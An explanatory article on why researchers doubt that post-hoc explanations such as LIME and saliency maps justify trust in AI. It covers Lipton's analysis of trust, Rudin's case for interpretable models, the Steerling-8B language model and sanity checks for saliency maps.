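# Why explainable-AI researchers doubt that post-hoc explanations can justify trust in AI

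## What post-hoc explanations are, and what Lipton asked about trust

A machine-learning model uses rules fitted to past examples to turn an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow its workings, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that researchers have often developed explanation methods to raise users' trust in a model, and that clinicians in one survey saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions.

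Three papers gave different reasons to doubt that such explanations can justify trust. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton asked what people mean by "trust" and "interpretability" and found no settled answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether popular explanation methods respond to what a model has learned. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can follow from the start. All of them wrote about classifiers and risk scores, before chatbots came into general use.

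### The main kinds of explanation

A saliency map is a picture showing how important each part of an input, usually each pixel, supposedly is to the output. In the simplest version, a computer calculates how much a slight change in each pixel's value would change the output, and draws the pixels with the largest effects brightest. Later tests cast doubt on many of these maps.

Explanation by example compares the network's internal activity on a new case with its activity on past cases and returns the closest matches. A doctor, for instance, sees a tumour next to others that the network handles in a similar way.

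Generated text explanations come from a second model, trained to explain decisions as a person would. Lipton describes a game-playing program in which one model chose the moves and another learned to describe the strategy by imitating human players' explanations of their own. Its explanations could be convincing and still have little to do with how the first model chose its moves.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a black box, either overall or near one input. LIME, the local method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes altered copies of the input, runs each copy through the black box, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that makes

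Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

as small as possible while keeping *g* simple. Here *f* is the black box, *z* runs over the altered copies, and the weight π(*z*) shrinks as a copy gets further from the original.

### A surrogate at work on a loan

In an invented example, a loan applicant earns €30,000 a year and owes €12,000. The bank's black-box model estimates the chance of repayment at 0.42. The bank lends only at 0.50 or above, so it refuses. LIME would normally make thousands of altered copies of the applicant's data, but four are enough to show the idea.

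| Income (€ thousand) | Debt (€ thousand) | Black box's output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the applicant) | 12 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 12 | 0.46 |
| 28 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 14 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.45 |

The linear model 0.42 + 0.020 × (income − 30) − 0.015 × (debt − 12) fits all five rows exactly. A bank could express this as "your low income counted most against you, then your debt". It could also use the formula to tell the applicant that another €4,000 of income would have secured the loan. Explanations like the second, which give a change that would have reversed the decision, are called counterfactual.

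Suppose the black box gives no credit for income above €32,000 to anyone who has recently changed jobs, and this applicant recently changed jobs. The applicant earns the extra €4,000 and reapplies. The surrogate predicts 0.50, but the black box returns 0.46, and the bank refuses again. The surrogate matched the black box on every case used to build it, so a report on its fit would have shown no problem.

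The explanation also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. If the altered copies had moved income and debt by €4,000 instead of €2,000, the fitted weight on income would have dropped from 0.020 to 0.015, the same size as the weight on debt. Income would no longer have counted most in the explanation, even though the black box and the applicant were the same. In the 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asks who is to say which of LIME's settings are correct when nobody has rigorously defined the objective. Random sampling adds further uncertainty, which is the subject of *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019).

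Switching methods can change the explanation even more. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, ran four explanation methods on one prediction about one person and got four markedly different rankings of the factors that mattered. They argue that there is generally no unique true reason for a complicated black box's prediction, so there is nothing to check the four rankings against.

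### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two, and illustrate the problem with an imagined text classifier. Its "explanations" highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet every explanation would be unfaithful, because the highlighted items had no special role in the computation.

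So a study showing that people do better with explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful. Asking people to rate faithfulness doesn't help either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also think it is unproductive to demand perfect faithfulness, since an explanation is an approximation and has to lose something. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. The loan surrogate would be faithful enough for small changes in income but not for larger ones.

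### What people want when they ask for trust

Lipton starts by asking why people want explanations of a classifier when they can already score it by comparing its outputs with the right answers on examples held back from training. If that score captured everything they cared about, they would have no reason to ask for an interpretation as well, so they probably want something the score leaves out. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring model to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write the last two as a formula for a computer to maximise.

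The score can also overstate how well a model will do on data from other sources. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-back posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME's explanations indicated that this was because the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. A version trained on cleaned-up posts scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Online workers who saw explanations of both versions mostly picked the one that did better on the web pages.

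Lipton considers several meanings of trust in a model. It might be confidence that the model will perform well, in which case a high enough test score is sufficient and interpretability serves no purpose. It might be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no further use. It might be confidence that the model will still do well when real conditions or aims differ from those in training. Or it might be willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control has no downside if the model errs only where people also err, but if it errs on cases that people find easy, there is always a reason to keep a human supervisor.

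In practice, people can have one of these kinds of trust in a model without the others. A police force might trust a crime-forecasting model to be accurate but not trust it to account for racial bias in the arrest records, or for the effect of sending more officers to the same streets. An explanation may also make people feel at ease with a model without giving them grounds for the other kinds of trust.

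### Pneumonia and asthma

Lipton's example of changed conditions comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up patient characteristics with a weight on each. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. A third system, less accurate than the networks, learned rules that people could read, including the strange rule that having asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

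The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care.

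The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to repair it. But they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but in a form that a person could correct by changing one weight.

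The case supports Lipton's point about accuracy. It is weaker support for post-hoc explanation, because researchers found the problem in a readable model and nobody had explained the networks. LIME might well have shown asthma counting in a patient's favour if someone had thought to run it on an asthmatic patient, but that result could hardly have ruled out similar patterns among patients the researchers had not examined.

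### Transparency, and why linear models do not always have it

Lipton splits interpretability into transparency, where people understand how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which may give them useful information without showing them the workings. He then finds three forms of transparency:

- **Simulatability**: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
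- **Decomposability**: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will arrive at a single solution even on new data.

Human beings have none of these. When people explain their decisions, they offer something closer to a post-hoc explanation, and the process that produces their reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. Lipton does see an advantage in post-hoc interpretability, because it doesn't require giving up an accurate model.

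Of the three forms of transparency, only algorithmic transparency clearly supports the popular view that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network might be easier to work through. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and a weight on an input that nobody can interpret means very little. Even weights on ordinary inputs are fragile. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. These problems don't count against a linear model with a few plain inputs, though, and Rudin prefers models small enough for people to manage.

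Lipton is also wary of giving up accuracy for transparency. Building simple models to win doctors' trust now could get in the way of better health care later, and he asks people to make sure that the demand for transparency isn't just institutional prejudice against new methods. This concern is in tension with his own pneumonia example, where the researchers did give up accuracy. By the AUC figures, logistic regression would put the wrong patient first in about 23 of every 100 pairs, and the networks in about 14. Those extra mistakes would presumably have harmed some patients. The researchers accepted a known loss to avoid a danger whose size they could not estimate, and Lipton's paper gives no rule for when that is the right choice.

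### Explanations made to please

Finally, Lipton warns that a developer who tunes explanations until people find them acceptable may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading. He points to university admissions and hiring, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden racial or gender discrimination.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on law students. Asked which facts a model for bail decisions should use, the students most wanted past jail terms and missed court dates, and most objected to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two facts the students most wanted, and fitted several surrogates to it. One surrogate left out race and gender, featured jail terms and missed court dates, and still agreed with the model 98.2% of the time, because other facts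 about a defendant correlate with race and gender and can stand in for them.

Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the flattering surrogate. A surrogate that mentioned all four facts and agreed with the model about as often as the flattering one persuaded only 10%. The study had 41 participants in four groups, so each percentage is based on about ten people, but the gap is very wide. The researchers set out to deceive, so the result shows that this kind of deception is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens by accident.

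An earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had the opposite result. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it sorted the animals by background. Of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 trusted it after seeing some of its predictions. After they also saw which parts of the pictures drove those predictions, only 3 did. In this experiment, the flaw was easy to recognise, and the people supplying the explanations wanted the students to find it.

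Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations build trust between people over repeated exchanges, in which the listener can check the reasons and a speaker who gives a false one loses credibility. An applicant who gets one explanation of one loan refusal can check very little, and the bank, which may not want its reasons checked, can choose the explanation method and its settings.

### Have researchers defined their terms since?

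Lipton complained in 2016 that authors called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He asked them to define it, and to state an objective for any post-hoc method and show evidence that the method met it. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, allows a rough check of whether researchers now define the term. It covers 617 papers on explainability and interpretability from three leading conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. About 77% offered a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability.

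The 11% is weaker evidence against the field than it looks. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They checked 25 of its answers by hand, spread over a list of 20 questions, and agreed with 22 of them (88%). If the error rate on the definition question was near 12%, it was about as large as the 11% itself. That question also covered only *mathematical* definitions, though a clear one in words would have met Lipton's request. About half the papers dealt mainly with inherently interpretable models, which their designers constrain so that people can follow them, so the figure does not describe post-hoc work alone.

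Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8% of them, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct but expected that they were because they matched expectations, which treats plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. The survey option "enhancing trust" could refer to any of Lipton's meanings of trust. It also implies that more trust is better, although the wolf experiment succeeded because trust went down.

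Most respondents were nonetheless satisfied: 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. These percentages are rough, since only 34 people responded and 70.6% of them were academics. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who liked the methods may have been more likely to respond. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Still, many respondents were using the methods to find patterns in data or debug a model, where an explanation can be useful as a source of hunches to check by other means.

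## Rudin's case for interpretable models over explained black boxes

Lipton gave no rule for when people should accept a less accurate model because they can understand it. Rudin argues that they seldom face that choice in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she makes two independent claims: that explanations of black boxes are unreliable by nature, and that people can usually build an inherently interpretable model that is just as accurate.

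### Why a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, a second model that approximates the black box. If a surrogate matched everything the black box computes, it would be equivalent to the black box, and people could use it instead. Any simpler surrogate must therefore differ from the black box on some inputs.

If a surrogate model agrees with a court's black box 90% of the time, about 100 of every 1,000 decisions come with an explanation that misdescribes the case. Nobody who sees only the explanations knows which 100 are wrong. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.

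The conclusion is too strong. Anyone who can run both models can find the 100 cases where their outputs differ and withhold those explanations. A statement can also be true of a model without reproducing it, such as "the score never falls when the number of past arrests rises". And an accurate model with a poor explanation is still accurate. The other 900 cases are a bigger problem, because the surrogate may give the wrong reasons even when it matches the model's output.

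### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its vendor keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race helped predict the scores in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race.

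Rudin replies that ProPublica's finding was about its own model rather than COMPAS. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores rise steeply for very young defendants, for instance, a linear surrogate can't fit the curve, and may assign part of the rise to race if the youngest defendants are disproportionately of one race. The surrogate could then predict COMPAS scores well while using a factor that COMPAS ignores. Lakkaraju and Bastani later did the reverse, building a surrogate that left out race although the model it explained used it.

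Rudin says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. Those correlations alone could give one racial group higher scores on average, so her argument doesn't clear COMPAS. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a name that would have fit what ProPublica built.

Rudin's objection to saliency maps is instead that they leave out too much. They show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. In one of her examples, a photograph's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute".

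Rudin also describes problems with courts' use of COMPAS, a secret formula that needs more than 130 facts about a person. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

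Much of this is an argument against secrecy. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it. Publishing a deep neural network wouldn't make it understandable, because people can't follow one even when they can see every number in it.

### Rules short enough to read

Rudin would replace such systems with models whose form people restrict in advance. She offers no single definition of interpretability, since the right restriction depends on the field. For tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records, it is often a limit on size, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The computer then looks for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

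(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

λ is the penalty added to a list's error rate for each rule it contains, and the list with the lower total is better. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. In an invented example, a list of 3 rules is wrong 34% of the time and a list of 10 rules is wrong 32% of the time. At λ = 0.01, the short list's total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long list's is 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the short list is better. At λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.343 and 0.330, so the long list is better.

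Finding the best model is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, uses mathematical theorems to rule out most of them without trying them. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find the best list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
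3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of predicting arrests that didn't happen and of missing arrests that did. The list uses age, prior offences and sex, and is free for anyone to use.

A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the list counts his age and sex against him, and his lawyer can argue that this is unfair. A judge can see that the current charge isn't a factor. Lipton's doubts about linear models with thousands of inputs don't apply to a list this short. But a readable list can still be unjust. Prior offences correlate with race here too, and the list predicts arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. Matching COMPAS's accuracy is also a modest achievement if that accuracy is low.

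### The Rashomon set

Rudin expects simple models to do as well elsewhere partly because of her experience. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when engineers could read a model, notice that it made no sense and correct the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, the interpretable models did as well as the black boxes. An interpretable model by a team that included Rudin won a prize.

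Rudin also makes a theoretical argument about the Rashomon set, the set of all models that fit a dataset about equally well. She argues that if this set contains many different models, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

Noise in the data helps make the set large. Suppose that 40% of people with identical records are arrested again within two years and 60% are not. No model that uses only those records can be right about more than 60% of these people, however complicated it is. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin said that she and her collaborators have since proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

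The argument is weaker where there is little noise. A clear photograph of a sparrow is usually enough to identify the bird, and a complicated network can use detail that a short list of rules would miss. For images, Rudin's group therefore builds networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. The comparisons determine the answer, but layers that nobody can read still calculate how similar two patches are.

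When the Rashomon set is large, even a faithful explanation of one model may not hold for another equally accurate model in the set, so two banks might give a borrower different reasons for refusing a loan, such as debt and income. Interpretable models have the same problem, since two equally accurate rule lists can treat the same person differently. Rudin counts having several accurate lists as an advantage, because experts can choose the one they find most sensible. But someone has to justify that choice on grounds other than the data.

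### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin doesn't expect companies to switch to interpretable models on their own. They can charge for a secret score but would struggle to charge for three published rules, and they don't bear the harm when a wrong score adds years to someone's prison sentence. She therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. A milder version would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

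The stricter rule depends on someone having looked for an interpretable model, which takes time and expertise. Regulators would also have to decide how close two models' accuracy must be to count as "the same". In the pneumonia project, the networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression, so the rule would not have banned them. It might have banned them if someone had found a more accurate interpretable model. The milder rule would at least make companies look for one, and Rudin thinks it might have a similar effect. She concedes that the stricter rule, applied too widely, could discourage companies from useful work.

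### Can an approximate explanation still help?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations have value even though they only approximate a black box. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw saliency maps than when they saw only the black box's output. The maps made them more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

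That is good evidence against the general claim that unfaithful explanations can't help. It doesn't refute Rudin's point about reasons, because people can make better decisions with explanations that are not faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with their imagined text classifier. The gain may also depend on the task. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch of lung and check whether it contains a lesion, but a judge who reads that a defendant's age raised the score can't observe what the defendant will do over the next two years.

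Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a model or made people and the model perform worse together. They suggest remedies such as having doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's. They also argue that human explanations are often biased and cause overconfidence too, and ask why post-hoc explanations should meet a higher standard. One answer is that if an interpretable model is equally accurate, a hospital can choose it and avoid the risk of a misleading explanation.

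### Trust from testing

Some philosophers think trust in AI doesn't require any explanation. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, for example from performance measures, formal methods and the competence of the experts involved.

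Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare a black-box model to paracetamol. Researchers still don't fully understand how the drug relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Babic and colleagues would trust a black box on similar terms if it is reliable and people can give a sound ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They don't defend post-hoc explanations, which two of them have called "fool's gold". They like interpretable models where people can build them, but think this is difficult for text and images.

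The strength of the comparison with a drug depends on how the model is tested. In a clinical trial, researchers give patients the drug and observe what happens. A test on past records shows only how a model would have scored. The pneumonia networks scored well on such tests while quite possibly rating asthmatic patients as low-risk. A trial in hospitals might have revealed the danger, but only by exposing those patients to it.

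Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood the system would trust it less. But the example also supports the case for readable models, since people can object to the red-car rule only if they know about it, and a check of average results could easily miss it.

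So testing can support trust without explanation. Rudin's preference still holds wherever a readable model tests equally well, because people get the same reliability and can also look for red-car rules. The two sides disagree less about other cases than they seem to. In the AIhub interview, Rudin said black boxes are generally fine when little is at stake or when a person can check the output, as when a doctor corrects a computer's outline of an organ on a scan.

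### Does the alternative reach language models?

Rudin's 2018 examples are mostly risk scores and image classifiers. In the 2026 interview, she said nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what that would mean.

Guide Labs, a company that Julius Adebayo co-founded and runs, has proposed an answer. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the design, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) gave a full report on the resulting model, Steerling-8B.

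At each position in a text, a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A final layer turns the hidden state into a score for every word that could go there. Steerling has an extra layer just before this step, which splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

An automatic system tagged the training text with about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as a subject or a tone of voice. The model forms roughly 100,000 more concepts without labels, and the residual is whatever neither set captures. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, each word's score splits into the same three parts. In an invented example, the word "verdict" might score 5.0, with 3.1 from labelled concepts such as criminal trials, 1.3 from unlabelled ones and 0.6 from the residual. A user can also turn a concept up or down to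 change what the model writes.

This sum is exact, so it avoids the mismatch between a surrogate and its black box. But it is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts would add up even if the concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues therefore train the model to rely on the residual as little as possible, partly by switching it off at random. They report that concepts then supplied 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to word scores. That figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much came from concepts that people could name in advance.

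Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company later names each unlabelled concept by looking at the words it promotes most. These names are post-hoc explanations, which the model is meant to avoid. On the company's own measure of coherence, unlabelled concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 and labelled ones 0.35 to 0.45.

Madsen and colleagues also tried leaving out the residual, but they kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results could be true, since a residual might help a model learn even if the finished model hardly depends on it.

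Madsen and colleagues state that inherent interpretability, as they use the term, "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". They promise answers to particular questions, such as which concepts raised the score of a given word. Those answers do not explain why the text activated the concepts, because the layers before the concepts form an ordinary large network. By Rudin's standard, people can follow only the last step of Steerling's computation.

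### What else a concept may carry

Even the last step is only as clear as the concepts' labels. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. The arithmetic would still correctly show how much the concept raised a word's score, but a reader would attribute the effect to sport. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a known problem for models built around concepts and offers ways to measure it.

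Leakage is hard to notice because the model's answers don't get worse. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to recognise men encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". One test is to predict the final answer twice, once from the true concept labels and once from the model's concept values. If the model's values predict it better, they contain information that the labels don't.

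*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that stopping leakage by forcing a model to use only its concepts can make it substantially worse at its task. It also treats side channels around the concepts as another route for leakage, and Steerling's residual is such a channel. Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by feeding the correct labels into the concept layer for part of the training and by penalising overlap between the labelled concepts and everything else. The overlap rose again, from 1.55 to 2.86 on their measure, when they trained the model to follow instructions.

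A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises a different worry, that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on what it does. Madsen and colleagues have a partial answer. They boosted randomly chosen concepts and had a language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly each one showed in the resulting text. The average was 1.25, compared with 0.03 for an earlier version of the model without any boost. So the concepts can affect the output, but the researchers had trained the model specifically to respond to boosting, and a concept with a misleading label could pass the same test.

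### What Steerling costs

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scores about 10% below the average of similar-sized open models on benchmarks, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Steerling averaged 51.6 across seven benchmarks, while the six other models averaged 57.8. The best of them, OLMo 2, scored 67.3. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, about 26% lower than the 45.4 averaged by five comparable models.

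These gaps don't show how much performance is lost to interpretability alone, because the models also differ in training data and computing power. The better evidence comes from smaller models that the researchers trained with and without the concept layer. The layer reduced performance slightly, and by the same amount across a thousandfold range of computing power. If that holds for much larger models, the accuracy argument against building in concepts is weak, though the leakage problem would remain.

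Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to Steerling through a product called Clarity. Its staff designed the model, the measures of interpretability and most of the tests. The company has released the model's weights, so outside researchers can check for leakage.

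## Tests of whether explanations reveal what a model does

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much saliency maps depend on the model they are meant to explain. They reasoned that an explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model has learned something different, or nothing. One of their two tests randomizes a network's learned weights, and the other trains the network on images with randomly shuffled labels.

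### Random weights and random labels

In the weight test, the researchers drew a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and drew the map again. They repeated this layer by layer towards the input until they had replaced all the learned weights. A map that stays the same throughout can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

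They ran this test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). They compared maps using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it both with and without the scores' plus or minus signs. They also compared the maps as pictures, using one measure of local structure and another of edge directions.

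| Method | How it scores pixels | After the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change in the pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Activity in the last layer that keeps the picture's layout, weighted by its effect on the output | Map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but drops negative values while working back from output to input | Map stays the same |
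| Guided GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation multiplied by GradCAM | Map stays the same |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient as the picture fades in from black, multiplied by the pixel's value | Map looks similar, but its signs change |

With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after several rounds of randomization, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change in the map's values. With the values' signs kept, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

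In the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained networks on these labels to over 95% training accuracy, which a network can reach only by memorizing the pictures. On new pictures the networks did no better than chance. The gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, and the digit was still clearly visible in the Integrated Gradients maps. The researchers ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so their evidence about photographs comes from the weight test.

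### Why the picture survives

Integrated Gradients and several other methods roughly multiply each pixel's value by a gradient, so if most of the picture is black, most of the scores are zero whatever the network has learned. In this invented example, the middle four pixels in a strip of eight are white, and the two gradients are random.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
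| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient A | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Gradient B | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Input × A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Input × B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two gradients is 0.02 when signs are ignored. Multiplying each gradient by the input raises it to 0.78, because both products highlight the same four pixels. A saliency map that shows only the size of each score would therefore show the white shape both times, even though the correlation between the products is 0 when signs are included.

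Guided Backpropagation's maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in a picture and uses no model or training data, even though the method doesn't multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance in a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the filter positions around it gave positive results. That pattern is the same across an even patch of sky but changes at the edge of a wing, so even a random filter produces outlines. The researchers suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deep networks.

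An untrained network could produce a plausible saliency map that neatly outlines a bird, so a person who sees such a map may be wrong to conclude that a trained network recognised the bird by its shape.

An explanation must pass both tests to be faithful, but passing them does not prove that it is. A program that used a network's weights to generate a random pattern of dots would pass both tests, because new weights would produce new dots, yet the dots would explain nothing. Researchers still sometimes overlook this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal under the weight test and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

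### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have determined the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good saliency map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case the two maps would match even if the explanation method were faithful to both networks.

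To separate these possibilities, they made tasks in which part of the picture doesn't matter. In one, they placed a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, beside one from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too easy to pass to be of much use.

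This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. In that case the map is no evidence about the network, whatever the reason for the similarity.

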